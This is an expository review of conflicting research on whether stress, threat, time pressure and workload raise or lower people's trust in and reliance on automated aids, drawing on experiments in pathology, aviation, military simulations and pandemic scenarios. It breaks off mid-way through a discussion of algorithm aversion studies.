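# Do threat and stress raise or lower trust in automation? The conflicting evidence

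## What is meant by trust, reliance, stress and threat

An automated aid is any system that recommends an action to a person or carries out part of a task for them. Examples include smoke alarms, autopilots, programs that read medical images and robots that guide people out of buildings. Many of these aids matter most when their users are in danger, in a hurry or short of attention. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have therefore studied whether stress and threat make people rely on such aids more or less. Their results conflict, partly because researchers have often measured different things under the same names.

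Suppose a driver is late for a flight, and her car's navigation system directs her off the highway onto side streets she does not know. Being late could reasonably lead her to obey at once, because she has no time to study the map. It could also reasonably lead her to stay on the highway, because a wrong turn would make her miss the flight and she at least knows where the highway goes.

### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an action

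The most common definition of trust in this field comes from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on trust between people and trust in machines. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in "a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Someone who can check every answer, or who loses nothing when an answer is wrong, has little need for trust. Another review, *The importance of incorporating risk into human-automation trust*, goes further and argues that people need trust only where a risk exists or where they believe one does. If so, an experiment with no stakes may be measuring something weaker than trust.

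Reliance is the act of following the aid's advice or leaving a task to it. Lee and See connect trust to reliance using a model from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein. Beliefs about the aid shape an attitude, in this case trust, which shapes an intention, which leads to behavior if circumstances allow. Workload, perceived risk, self-confidence and the effort of switching the aid on also affect the intention. An operator who trusts the aid and intends to use it may still run out of time to engage it, while one who doubts the aid may leave a task to it because they are too busy to do it themselves. Lee and See therefore conclude, in an often-quoted phrase, that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance".

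People's trust in an aid only weakly predicts how much they use it. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, collected published correlations between trust ratings and use. The weighted average was 0.15, so differences in trust accounted for only about 2 percent of the differences in use. Individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, and the highest came from a study of six people. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, the journal version of the review, warn against assuming that more trusting people use an aid more. These correlations compare different people, but Patton also found that when experimenters make an aid more reliable, trust and use generally rise together. A trust questionnaire can therefore predict fairly well how a group will respond to a better aid, even if it poorly predicts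 which members will use it. Stress can also make trust ratings and behavior diverge.

Reliance can go wrong in two ways. Overreliance means following the aid when it is wrong, or when the user would do better alone. In Lee and See's example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. Disuse means ignoring or overriding an aid that would have improved the result, as some paper mill operators did when they rejected automated controllers. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) applies the same distinction to language models. It also treats overreliance as a behavior rather than a feeling, and adds that it is typically unintended. For example, a programmer who accepts generated code with a security hole did not mean to hand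 over responsibility.

People can rely more on an aid without overrelying on it. If an aid is right 90 percent of the time and people alone would be right 60 percent of the time, stress that makes them follow the aid more often probably helps them. Whether a change in reliance is good or bad depends on how often the aid was right and how well the person would have done without it.

### How experimenters measure reliance

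The crudest measure is agreement, the share of decisions on which the user's answer matches the aid's. It is a poor measure because two competent parties will often agree without either influencing the other. Most experiments on AI advice now avoid this problem by having participants answer once before seeing the advice and again afterwards. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experimental papers in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, and 20 of them used some version of this procedure.

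For choices between fixed options, the usual measure is the switch rate, which is the share of disagreements with the aid in which the user changes to the aid's answer. McGuire and Bernkopf (2023), in *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation*, used it with 80 people at the US Naval Postgraduate School, most of them on active duty. Participants picked the next number in a sequence of ones, twos and threes, then saw an AI partner's pick. On average, the two initially disagreed on 56 percent of trials, and only those trials counted toward the switch rate. Someone who disagreed on 56 trials out of 100 and switched to the AI's answer on 28 of them would have a switch rate of 0.5.

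Numerical judgments allow a finer measure, the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a person first estimates 40, receives the advice 60, and settles on 50. The person has moved 10 of the 20 points toward the advice, so the weight of advice is 10/20, or 0.5. A value of 0 means the advice changed nothing, and 1 means the person adopted it entirely. Values can also fall outside that range. If the person had reacted against the advice and dropped to 35, the weight would have been −5/20, or −0.25.

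The formula divides by zero if the advice equals the first estimate. If the two are close, as *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) notes, the ratio becomes unstable. With a first estimate of 40 and advice of 41, for example, a final answer of 43 gives a weight of 3. Many researchers clip such values to the range from 0 to 1, which, as Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stuck on Suggestions*, can hide how strongly people responded. An alternative formula divides the size of the person's move by the sum of that move and the distance still left to the advice. The result always stays between 0 and 1, but it doesn't show whether the person moved toward the advice or away from it. The person who dropped from 40 to 35 would score 5/30, about 0.17, as if they had taken a little of the advice. A stressor that drove people away from an aid could therefore register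 on this measure as a rise in reliance.

Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier research in which people moved about 30 percent of the way toward advice on average. Moving about halfway would generally be sensible when the advice is well meant and independent of one's own guess. An average can also combine people who adjust toward advice with people who reject it entirely. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), an experiment in which investors revised a pension portfolio after a recommendation, the mean weight on the advice was 0.51 among those who changed anything, but 0.41 when the calculation included the 77 investors, nearly a fifth of the sample, who left their portfolios alone. A stressor could lower such an average by making everyone a bit more cautious or by making a few more people reject the advice entirely, and the average alone would not show which had happened.

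Neither measure suits an aid that does part of the work itself, such as an autopilot. For these aids, experimenters count how often the user intervenes in the aid's share of the work, or measure how long the user leaves the aid switched off. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, separate several such behaviors. Intervention means taking over manually, even from an aid that is working correctly. Delegation means handing over a task that one could do oneself, and compliance means acting on the aid's recommendation. In their experiment, 17 US Army aviators performed four simulated flight tasks at once. The researchers recorded whether each aviator turned the automation on unasked or only after a prompt, and how long it ran.

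Research groups use these terms differently. In work on alarms, "compliance" often means responding when the alarm sounds, while "reliance" means carrying on as normal while it is silent. Patton calls the two together "dependence", and "reliance" in the broad sense also covers both. A frightened operator might well respond to every alarm and also keep checking the gauges when the alarm is silent, which would be more compliance but less reliance in the narrow sense.

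### Trust against self-confidence

In the classic account, people rely on an aid when their trust in it exceeds their self-confidence, which is their belief in their own ability to do the task without it. Otherwise they do the task by hand. This rule goes back to experiments in simulated process control that John Lee and Neville Moray published in the early 1990s. Operators with high self-confidence and low trust tended to use manual control, while those with low self-confidence tended to use the automatic controller.

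Lee and See describe a driving study that illustrates the rule. Errors by a navigation aid reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a familiar city than in an unfamiliar one, where they had less knowledge of their own to use instead.

Patton later tested the comparison between trust and self-confidence in three experiments, one with a warehouse management task and two in which participants had to detect hostile ships. In all three, the gap between trust and self-confidence was related to how much people used the automation. Making the warehouse task harder changed neither people's use of the aid nor their self-confidence. If reliance depends on this gap, a harder task should change reliance only when it changes trust or self-confidence, and here it apparently changed neither enough to matter.

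Stress could change either side of the comparison between trust and self-confidence. Suppose a person rates their trust in an aid at 6 out of 10 and their own ability at 5, and so uses the aid. If stress lowers their self-confidence to 3, they will be more inclined to keep using the aid. If it makes them dwell on what happens when the aid fails, and their trust drops to 4, they will do the task themselves. If it lowers both ratings by 2 points, they will keep using the aid as before. The rule alone therefore doesn't predict whether stress raises or lowers reliance, and a study that records only reliance cannot show whether trust or self-confidence changed.

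Stress might also bypass the comparison. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), an earlier paper from Rosbach's group, pathology experts estimated the share of tumor cells in tissue images with an AI's help. Under a time limit, their average reliance rose from 0.49 to 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, while their average confidence barely changed, from 3.65 to 3.63 on a five-point scale. They may have had less time to form a view of their own. This is thin evidence, because the experts rated their confidence in the estimates they made with the AI's help, which is not quite the self-confidence the rule refers to.

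### What experimenters do to produce stress

Stress is the physical and mental response to demands that strain a person's ability to cope. Threat is the prospect of harm, which may be physical danger, loss of money or harsh judgment by others. A stressor is what an experimenter uses to cause stress. Stressors differ so much between studies that they may explain some of the disagreement in the results.

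Time pressure is one of the easiest stressors to create. Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts judge half of their images under a time limit. They note that earlier results conflict even for this one stressor. A 2008 experiment found more dependence on automation under time limits, while a 2022 experiment found less. McGuire and Bernkopf argue, more fundamentally, that time pressure and stress are different things. A calm person with four seconds to answer may still follow the aid because there is no time to do anything else.

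Workload is the ratio of the mental effort a task requires to the effort a person has available. Experimenters raise it by making the main task harder or by adding a second one. The surroundings can also raise it, as in Patton's example of the same drive on a clear highway and in fog with heavy traffic. In the experiment by Ranes and colleagues, pilots were more likely to accept the automation's prompts when they reported a higher workload, but their trust ratings did not predict acceptance. With 17 pilots, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of trust.

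Social evaluation is the threat of other people's judgment. The standard way to produce it is the Trier Social Stress Test, which causes stress through that judgment and a lack of control. *Cognitive appraisal modulates Theta Burst Stimulation effects on stress-reactive rumination and affect* describes a version in which participants had three minutes to prepare for a mock job interview. They then spoke for five minutes about their strengths to two people in white lab coats, who did not respond to any friendly signal. Next, they were unexpectedly told to count aloud backward from 2081 in steps of 13 for five minutes, starting again after every mistake, while the panel urged them to go faster. The experimenters also told participants that a camera was recording them for experts to assess, but did not tell them how long the test would last.

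Researchers often check that the test has worked by measuring cortisol, a stress hormone, in saliva. McGuire and Bernkopf ran every session after noon, because cortisol levels change by themselves after waking, and asked participants not to eat, smoke or exercise for an hour beforehand. Half the participants took the Trier test and half took a placebo version. In the last two of five saliva samples, when cortisol should have risen, the stressed group averaged 0.26 and 0.27 and the placebo group 0.16 and 0.15. Scores on an anxiety questionnaire rose by nearly ten points in the stressed group and did not reliably change in the placebo group. Cortisol and reported feelings do not always agree. *Smelling the romantic partner's natural body odor increases psychological and autonomic but not cortisol stress responses*, which also used the Trier test, reports such a difference as its main result.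 Researchers who measure only cortisol, or only feelings, may misjudge how stressed their participants were.

An experimenter can also give participants money that they lose through wrong answers, which differs from only paying them for right ones. McGuire and Bernkopf paid 40 cents for each correct answer and took nothing away, because they feared that losses would add a second stressor to the one they were studying.

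Physical danger is the hardest kind of threat to create in a laboratory. Some researchers ask participants to imagine it. Pearson and colleagues (2016) used an online survey to study perceived risk and trust in 126 undergraduates. Surveys are cheap and harmless, but respondents don't believe they are in danger. Other researchers stage the danger, for example with smoke and an alarm that participants take to be real.

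There is no strong reason to expect these procedures to affect reliance in the same way. A time limit removes the chance to check the aid's answer, and workload removes the attention needed to check it. The Trier test removes neither. In McGuire and Bernkopf's experiment, it ended before the task with the AI began, so any effect had to come from the state it left people in. McGuire and Bernkopf expected that state to weaken deliberate thinking and so raise reliance. A possible loss makes the consequences of each error worse, whether the error is the aid's or the user's. The procedures also differ in whether the aid can help with the threat. Advice about a number sequence cannot protect anyone from an unfriendly panel, whereas in a staged fire the aid may be offering the only way out that the participant can see.

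## The case that stress and threat increase reliance

Someone who disagrees with an automated aid can work through the problem again or accept the aid's answer. Working through it takes time and attention, which people under stress are often short of, while accepting the answer takes almost no effort. People under stress should therefore rely more on automated aids, even if they think no better of them than before.

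The claim that stress and threat increase reliance on automation is easier to defend than the claim that they increase trust in it. The evidence is fairly good when "stress" means a time limit or a heavy workload, but there is much less evidence that fear has the same effect.

### Why stress might make people rely more

The argument begins with the claim that stress makes people worse at careful reasoning. *Acute stress impairs decision-making at varying levels of decision complexity* (Doroc, Yadav and Murawski, 2025) reports an experiment that supports it. In a laboratory, 42 people, mostly university students, took the Trier Social Stress Test on one day and a placebo version on another. After each test, they spent about an hour on 72 puzzles, with up to 40 seconds for each. They had to decide whether any combination of eight items, each with a value and a weight, would reach a target value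 without exceeding a weight limit. For example, they might need items worth at least $158 that together weighed no more than 80 kilograms. Because these puzzles have right answers, the experiment can show that people decided worse under stress, and not just that their preferences changed.

The main analysis covered the 27 participants whose cortisol clearly rose after the stress test. They solved about 80 percent of the puzzles on average. When the cortisol response was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between sessions), accuracy was 1.7 percentage points lower. Accuracy was 4.5 points lower on puzzles where participants ran out of time, but the difference on the other puzzles was too small to distinguish from zero. Doroc and colleagues noticed this contrast between the two kinds of puzzle only while exploring the data, so a new experiment is needed to confirm it.

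Most of these effects are small. If people rely on an aid because they do worse alone, a loss of one or two points gives them little reason to rely on it more. The loss was much larger when stressed participants ran out of time on puzzles that had a solution. Their accuracy was 25 points lower, which left it close to chance. They tended to answer "no", as people naturally would after searching and finding nothing.

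Participants under pressure thus seem to have fallen back on a simple rule. Nobody in this experiment had an aid. If they had, the simplest rule might have been to copy its answer, but a person whose fallback answer is "no" might stick to it whatever the aid recommends.

Stress could also increase reliance by lowering people's self-confidence relative to their trust in the aid. Anxiety might reduce confidence even in someone who is still performing well. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2012 paper by Francesca Gino, Alison Wood Brooks and Maurice Schweitzer, which reports that feeling anxious leads people to seek and use advice. That paper is about advice in general, not automated aids, so it supports the argument only indirectly.

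Finally, a busy person may not check the aid's answer. In *Task Load and Automation Use in an Uncertain Environment*, a master's thesis at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, Daly (2002) describes an earlier simulation of military command. Participants who suspected that an enemy had tampered with their information could contact another source to verify it. They said afterwards that they had been too busy to do so, or had forgotten they could. People can therefore leave information unchecked without trusting it more.

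These explanations lead to different predictions. If people rely more because they cannot check the automation's output, giving them enough time should remove the effect. If they rely more because stress lowers their self-confidence, the effect should persist when they have plenty of time and be weaker in experts who are sure of their own skill.

### Time limits

Rosbach's pathology experiment is the best recent evidence on time limits. In it, 28 experts, most with more than 15 years' experience, estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images, with a ten-second countdown for half of the images. Two weeks later they repeated the task with an AI's prediction beside each image. The predictions came from a working model rather than a script, and they were highly accurate on only about half the images.

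Reliance, measured by a version of the weight of advice that stays between 0 and 1, averaged 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. If the countdown made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear less than 2 percent of the time (p = 0.017).

That measure doesn't distinguish moving toward the advice from moving away from it, but a second analysis by Rosbach and colleagues does. They estimated how strongly each final answer depended on the expert's own first estimate and on the AI's prediction. A prediction ten points higher went with a final answer 4.1 points higher without the countdown and 4.8 points higher with it. The weight on the experts' own first estimates dropped from 0.57 without the countdown to 0.50 with it. So the experts moved toward the AI's predictions, apparently more when they were in a hurry.

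Some of this shift may come from the way the experiment measured reliance. The experts began both rounds with the same images and the same time condition, so their first estimates of the hurried images were hurried too. Those estimates were less accurate, with an average error of 15.3 points compared with 13.6 for the unhurried ones. A hurried estimate reflects an expert's judgment poorly, so it will be worse at predicting a second estimate two weeks later. The AI's prediction could then look more influential even if the experts gave it no extra weight. No group repeated the task without the AI, so it is hard to know how much of the shift this explains. Showing the advice seconds after the first estimate would largely avoid the problem.

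Experts also relied less on the AI when they had been more confident in their unaided estimates, by about 0.03 for each point on a five-point scale. If stress increased reliance only by lowering confidence, confidence would have to fall by two points to explain the countdown's effect of 0.06. That would be a very large fall, so the lack of time to think probably mattered more. Experience made a bigger difference than confidence, as each step up on a four-step scale was associated with a 0.06 reduction in reliance.

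In the study by Rosbach and colleagues, the extra reliance under time pressure did not come with more cases in which an expert abandoned a correct judgment for the AI's wrong one. There were 19 such cases among 280 judgments with the countdown and 19 among 280 without it, about 7 percent each. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 percent, the share of tumor cells that a common DNA test requires. The final estimates in these cases missed by more under time pressure, an average of 28 points compared with 19, but 19 cases in each condition are too few to say much about severity.

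The AI helped overall. Experts using it under time pressure had an average error of 12.2 points, lower than when they worked alone even without a countdown. Relying more on an aid that improves results can be the right response when time is short.

Other experiments on time pressure also conflict, as the two from 2008 and 2022 do. Rice and Keller reported greater reliance under time limits in 2009. In an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, people predicted students' performance with an AI's help, and those with less time stayed closer to its answers. But in an experiment on consumers' price judgments, time pressure did not change how strongly people relied on the first number they saw. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the task. One plausible reason is that time limits matter most when a person could catch the aid's errors but needs time to do it. A ten-second limit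 changes little if checking takes a second, or if nobody could check the answer even in an hour.

### Workload

Daly's own experiment separates workload from trust unusually well. Forty graduate students and officer cadets played weapons directors aboard a military surveillance aircraft, sending friendly planes to intercept enemy ones. An automated aid recommended what each plane should do. Participants could accept one recommendation with a single click or accept all the current ones from a menu. Directing a plane by hand took at least three clicks and careful positioning.

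Daly varied the workload and the briefing. Half the participants had to handle about two and a half times as many aircraft as the rest. Within each half, some read that all systems were working, while others read that an enemy attack had made the aid's recommendations about 15 percent less reliable. The attack was fictional, and everyone used the same software. Each of the four groups had ten people, who rated their trust in the aid from 1 to 6 after the simulation.

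| What the briefing said about the aid | Workload | Average trust (1 to 6) | Recommendations accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working normally | Low | 4.72 | 82% |
| Working normally | High | 4.90 | 84% |
| Less reliable after an attack | Low | 3.54 | 42% |
| Less reliable after an attack | High | 3.38 | 62% |

Workload made almost no difference to people who believed the aid was sound, since they already accepted most of its recommendations and had little room to accept more. Among people who had reason to doubt the aid, the busy group accepted 62 percent of recommendations and the less busy group 42 percent, although both groups had similarly low trust in it. The busy group still accepted fewer recommendations than people who thought the aid was sound, so workload seems to have partly overridden their distrust without reducing it.

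This fits the idea that people accept advice when doing so takes less effort, since accepting it here took fewer clicks. It doesn't show that busy people overrelied on the aid, because its recommendations were no worse than before. The groups of ten were also small, and the difference between the two doubtful groups was barely statistically significant. Daly, his supervisor David Biros and Gregg Gunsch published an article on task load and trust in 2004, which later writers cite as evidence that higher workload increases reliance. It appears to draw on this experiment, so it probably shouldn't count as independent evidence.

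The thesis also gives a reason the effect might sometimes reverse. It quotes the organizational theorist Karl Weick, who held that people under strain abandon recently learned responses and return to older, simpler ones. A pilot who has flown with an autopilot for years might therefore keep using it under stress, while someone who received a new aid last week might go back to doing the job by hand. Daly's participants learned both methods on the day of the experiment, so the results can't show how ingrained habits affect reliance.

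The same link appeared among the US Army aviators, whose automation offered to take over a task when their performance dropped below a threshold. Pilots rated their workload an average of 20.8 on the simulator's sliding scale when they accepted these offers, and 15.9 when they didn't. This correlation doesn't establish that workload caused them to accept. A pilot losing control of a task, for example, might both feel busier and see more clearly that the help was worth having.

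Ranes and colleagues varied the difficulty of the flight tasks, but this did not predict how much pilots used the automation. This is only weak evidence against an effect of workload, because every session mixed easy and hard periods and only their pattern differed. One pattern used difficulty levels of 3, 9, 6, 9 and 3, averaging 6, and the other used 9, 3, 9, 6 and 9, averaging 7.2. Comparing consistently easy sessions with consistently hard ones would have been a better test.

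Pilots performed better when the automation was on for longer, but they did not report a lower workload. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the pilots kept monitoring the automation while it worked. Pilots who turned it on unprompted tended to leave it on for longer than those who responded to a prompt. People who accept a prompt in a busy moment may therefore rely on the automation fairly briefly, and an experiment that counts only acceptances could overstate how much control they give up.

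### Life-or-death decisions

People can also defer to AI when lives appear to be at stake. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with a simulated armed drone, one with 135 undergraduates in a laboratory and one with 423 people online. Participants first saw pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation after a drone strike. In each of 12 rounds, they then saw eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each, each marked with a symbol for "enemy" or "ally". One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and participants answered again, then chose whether to fire a missile.

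The robot had introduced itself as fallible, but participants did not know that its opinions were random. It disagreed with them in half the rounds, regardless of who was right. When it disagreed, they changed their answers in 58 percent of cases in the laboratory and 67 percent online. Before hearing the robot, they had been right 72 percent of the time in the laboratory and 65 percent online. In the rounds where it disagreed, their accuracy fell to 54 and 41 percent, respectively. UC Merced's news article about the experiment, *Study* (2024), says that about two-thirds of people let the robot change their minds. The figure is actually the share of disagreements in which participants changed their answers, and many participants may have changed some answers and kept others.

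Deferring was especially harmful to accuracy here because a robot that disagreed could be right only when the participant was wrong. Someone who always deferred when the robot disagreed would have scored about 28 percent in those rounds in the laboratory and about 35 percent online.

The answers fit the idea that people weigh their trust in a machine against their confidence in themselves. In the laboratory, participants who changed their answer had rated their initial confidence at 49 out of 100 on average, while those who kept it had rated theirs at 66. Participants who considered the robot more intelligent changed their answer more often. Online participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9.

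But everyone in both experiments faced the same imagined stakes, so neither had a low-threat group for comparison. The first compared a robot in the room with the same robot on a screen, and the second compared robots that were more or less humanlike. The difficulty of the memory task alone might explain why people deferred. A better test would keep the images and the robot but give half the participants harmless labels, such as "full truck" and "empty truck". If those participants deferred just as often, the imagined danger would not explain the deference.

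The task also didn't put people under much strain. Holbrook and colleagues write that it "could not be described as particularly stressful", and participants had unlimited time to answer. The researchers suggest that demanding and threatening situations might make people more likely to treat machines as humanlike and to trust them, but they leave this for future work. The experiments show that people will defer to a bad adviser in a grave setting, but they don't show that the gravity of the setting caused the deference.

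One result hints at the opposite. Participants were less willing to change an initial judgment of "ally" than one of "enemy", so they resisted the robot more when following it could mean killing people they had taken for civilians. This is the closest thing in the data to a comparison of consequences, and it suggests that the prospect of doing harm can make people more cautious about advice.

### More reliance without more trust

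A skeptic could accept nearly all of this evidence and still deny that threat makes people trust automation. Time pressure and workload are not the same as fear, and they can leave people with no practical alternative to the aid, so people may rely on it without trusting it. Daly's results support this objection, since high workload increased acceptance of a doubtful aid by 20 percentage points while trust stayed flat. In the pathology experiment, the researchers did not ask about trust, and in the aviation experiment, trust ratings did not predict whether pilots accepted help.

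Studies that measured trust under load have had mixed results. Ranes and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Sato and colleagues, which reports that trust in automation rose when people did several demanding tasks at once in a scenario involving risk. But in an experiment where people chose routes for a simulated military convoy, trust fell as workload rose. The evidence for greater reliance is therefore stronger than the evidence for greater trust.

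A defender of the view could reply that the difference hardly matters in an emergency, because the result of following a faulty instruction is the same whether the crew trusted the aid or were too busy to question it. That is reasonable if the question is how much people will rely on an aid, but the two causes call for different remedies. Warning people that an aid is unreliable may lower their trust, yet Daly's busiest participants had received such a warning and still accepted most of the recommendations. More time, fewer simultaneous tasks or a quicker way to check the answer might help them more.

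The reply also doesn't show that fear increases reliance. Outside the laboratory, danger often comes with haste and overload, which may partly explain why people have followed robots in staged fires. But danger also gives people a reason to examine advice more closely when it could hurt them. A frightened person with a minute to spare may use it to check the aid, which a ten-second countdown would prevent. To measure the effect of fear alone, researchers would have to frighten people and still leave them enough time to check the aid.

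## The case that stress and threat increase skepticism

One argument is that danger makes people more skeptical of automated aids because trusting a bad one could do more harm. For example, a nurse may accept an infusion pump's dose calculations without much thought. If a patient suddenly gets worse, a wrong dose could kill him, so she has a stronger reason to work out the dose herself.

There is some evidence that stress lowers trust in automation, and much stronger evidence that people trust and use automated aids less after seeing them make mistakes. Supporters of the view that stress lowers trust often cite the second finding as evidence for it, but seeing an aid make mistakes is different from being under stress.

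### Why threat might make people more skeptical

People under threat give bad news more weight than calm people do. Globig, Witte and colleagues (2021), in *Under Threat, Weaker Evidence Is Required to Reach Undesirable Conclusions*, tested this with 83 people in London and at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They told 40 participants that they would have to give a filmed speech on a surprise topic to a panel, and showed them the room. These participants also had 30 seconds to attempt six hard math problems. The other 43 got easy problems and expected to write a short essay that nobody would judge. Anxiety scores rose by an average of 41 percent in the threatened group and fell by 6 percent in the other. The speech never took place, but the threatened group expected it throughout the main task.

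That task was a game in which televisions and telephones moved along a conveyor belt. Each item had a 60 percent chance of being a television in a "television factory" and a 40 percent chance in a "telephone factory". Participants watched as many items as they liked, then judged which factory they were in. They earned points for a correct answer. They also won points for being in one kind of factory and lost points for being in the other, regardless of their answer, so one answer was good news and the other bad news, but they earned nothing for wishful thinking.

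Which factory pays doesn't affect how to weigh the evidence. Each television multiplies the odds of a television factory over a telephone factory by 1.5, and each telephone cancels out one television. After six televisions and four telephones, the odds are 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25 to 1, in favor of a television factory.

Calm participants needed stronger evidence to accept bad news than good news. They correctly identified 80 percent of the factories that paid them but only 72 percent of those that cost them money. For threatened participants the figures were 76 and 77 percent. Globig and colleagues fitted a model that treats a judgment as a running total, which moves toward one of two thresholds as evidence comes in. Threat clearly changed how fast the total moved, but not its starting point, which would have shifted if people expected bad news before seeing any evidence. In the calm group the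 rate was 0.63 in good factories and 0.46 in bad ones. In the threatened group the rates were 0.55 and 0.63, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

Threat seems to have removed a bias toward good news without making people clearly pessimistic. Threatened participants looked at about as many items as calm ones before answering, and were about as accurate overall. The headline of a news release about the experiment, Neuroscience News' *When Stressed, People Are Quicker to Jump to the Worst Conclusions*, gives a different impression.

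Nobody in this game had an automated aid, so applying the result to automation is an extrapolation. For someone who depends on an aid, a malfunction is bad news, so a frightened operator might give full weight to an odd reading that a calm one might explain away. But an alarm is also bad news, and by the same reasoning a frightened operator should believe it more readily. Threat should therefore increase skepticism mainly about reassuring output, such as a display showing that all is well. In an experiment that tested only warnings, threat might make people follow an aid more, and in one that tested only reassurances, it might make them follow it less.

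A wish for control could also make people skeptical of automation. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. A slight change can do little to correct a serious error, so people may value control for its own sake. Danger might strengthen the wish for control, because someone who takes over can act, while someone who leaves the task to the aid can only wait. This effect of danger is a conjecture, however, and some frightened people might prefer to hand control to something they consider more capable.

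Finally, judging an aid well takes effort. A person has to remember how often it has been right, decide whether the present case is similar, and compare the aid's ability with their own. People under stress may skip these steps and fall back on old habits, as Weick held. This leads to disuse only if they are used to working without the aid. In their literature review *Stressed decision makers and use of decision aids*, Adya and Phillips-Wren (2019) note that decision aids can help in stressful situations but that people sometimes misuse them.

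Research on trust between people offers some indirect support. *To trust, or not to trust?* reports an experiment with the Trust Game, in which one player decides how much money to hand to another, who can return some of it or keep it all. Acute stress lowered trust overall, but individual differences in how strongly participants' bodies reacted predicted more trust. A human partner can also choose to cheat, which is a different risk from a machine making a mistake.

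### Lower trust without lower reliance

*Impact of Stress Induced by Public Health Emergency on Human-AI Interaction* (Yang, Zhu and Rau, 2026) provides the most direct recent evidence that stress lowers trust in an AI adviser. At Tsinghua University in Beijing, the researchers divided 36 people aged 18 to 32 into three groups of 12. Each participant read a short text about a mild, moderate or severe emergency in the COVID-19 pandemic, depending on their group, and spent three minutes imagining being in it.

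Participants then made 15 choices about life in quarantine, five each about a daily schedule, supplies for themselves, and supplies for a group. Each choice had four options and no correct answer. Participants chose first, then saw the recommendation of a virtual adviser called NAO and could keep their answer or switch. The experimenters had told them that NAO used advanced machine learning to give professional recommendations.

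The severe scenario produced stress. Negative emotion scores rose by 10.2 points in the high-stress group and 4.5 points in the medium-stress group, but did not reliably change in the low-stress group. Skin conductance, which rises with bodily arousal, increased reliably only in the high-stress group.

Trust, rated on a 12-item questionnaire with a 7-point scale, averaged 3.69 in the high-stress group and 4.66 in the low-stress group. This is a large difference, about 1.15 standard deviations, and one this size would arise by chance about 3 percent of the time if stress had no effect. With 12 people in each group, the true effect could easily be much smaller.

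The three groups' switch rates did not differ significantly. When choosing supplies for a group, high-stress participants switched more often than low-stress ones (0.55 compared with 0.30), but rates varied so much between people that the difference could be due to chance. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads gives a plausible range from slightly less switching under high stress to about 0.5 more. The experiment was therefore too small to show that stress leaves reliance unchanged, but there was no sign that lower trust led to disuse.

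The interviews afterwards suggest a reason. One high-stress participant largely ignored NAO when choosing personal supplies, but when choosing for the group "felt unsure of myself, so I almost always followed its advice". Five other high-stress participants also said they were more likely to consider its suggestions for the group, because they thought NAO would know better than they did what most people need. Yang and colleagues did not find this pattern among low-stress participants. If people compare their trust in an aid with their self-confidence, stress may have lowered both, and lowered self-confidence more when other people's welfare was at stake. The researchers didn't measure self-confidence, so this is a guess based on half of one small group.

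A worse mood might also have lowered the trust ratings. Someone who has just imagined a severe emergency may agree more readily with any negative statement, and five of the twelve questions were worded so that agreement meant distrust. The researchers could have checked this by also asking participants to rate something unrelated to NAO, such as the reliability of a household appliance. If those ratings had fallen as much, the result would be weak evidence about trust in AI.

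Yang and colleagues also used light sensors on the forehead to track blood oxygen in the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in reasoning and decision-making. When participants chose alone, 9 of 19 sensor channels showed a significant rise in the high-stress group and 3 in the low-stress group. When NAO advised them, the high-stress group's count fell to 4 and the low-stress group's rose to 7. The researchers suggest that the drop reflects lower trust and less willingness to engage with the system. It could equally mean that stressed participants left more of the reasoning to NAO, which would be closer to reliance. Counting significant channels is also a weak way to compare groups, because a small difference can put a channel above the significance threshold in one group and below it in the other.

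Yang and colleagues cite Kelly Litaker and Christopher Mayhorn's 2020 conference paper, *Influences of Stress on Interactions with Decision Support*, for the idea that stress lowers both trust and reliance. They connect its findings to the "fight or flight" response, in which the body prepares to confront or escape danger. Their own experiment also found that stress lowered trust, but not that it lowered reliance.

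### Disuse after visible errors

The evidence that errors cause disuse is much stronger. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which students at Cameron University in Oklahoma looked at slides of terrain and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was present. An automated aid also gave a verdict. Students considered the aid trustworthy at first, but after seeing it make errors they distrusted it even when it was reliable. When the researchers explained why the aid might err, students trusted it and relied on it more, even when that trust was unwarranted.

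*Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* reports an experiment with the same task in which overreliance was a bigger problem than disuse. In it, 91 students viewed 226 slides, with or without an aid that was right about 90, 75 or 60 percent of the time. Overreliance was about twice as common as disuse, with rates of 0.27 and 0.13, whatever the aid's reliability. People looking for the same hidden soldiers can therefore abandon a good aid too easily in one experiment and follow its mistakes too readily in another.

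*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports the best-known experiments on errors. The title is the paper's term for people's tendency to choose a human forecaster over a better algorithm. The five studies had 2,367 participants in total. In the first, 361 people at the University of Pennsylvania used details from business school students' applications to predict how well the students had done. Each prediction was a percentile, a rank from the bottom to the top of the class on a scale of 100. A statistical model made predictions from the same information.

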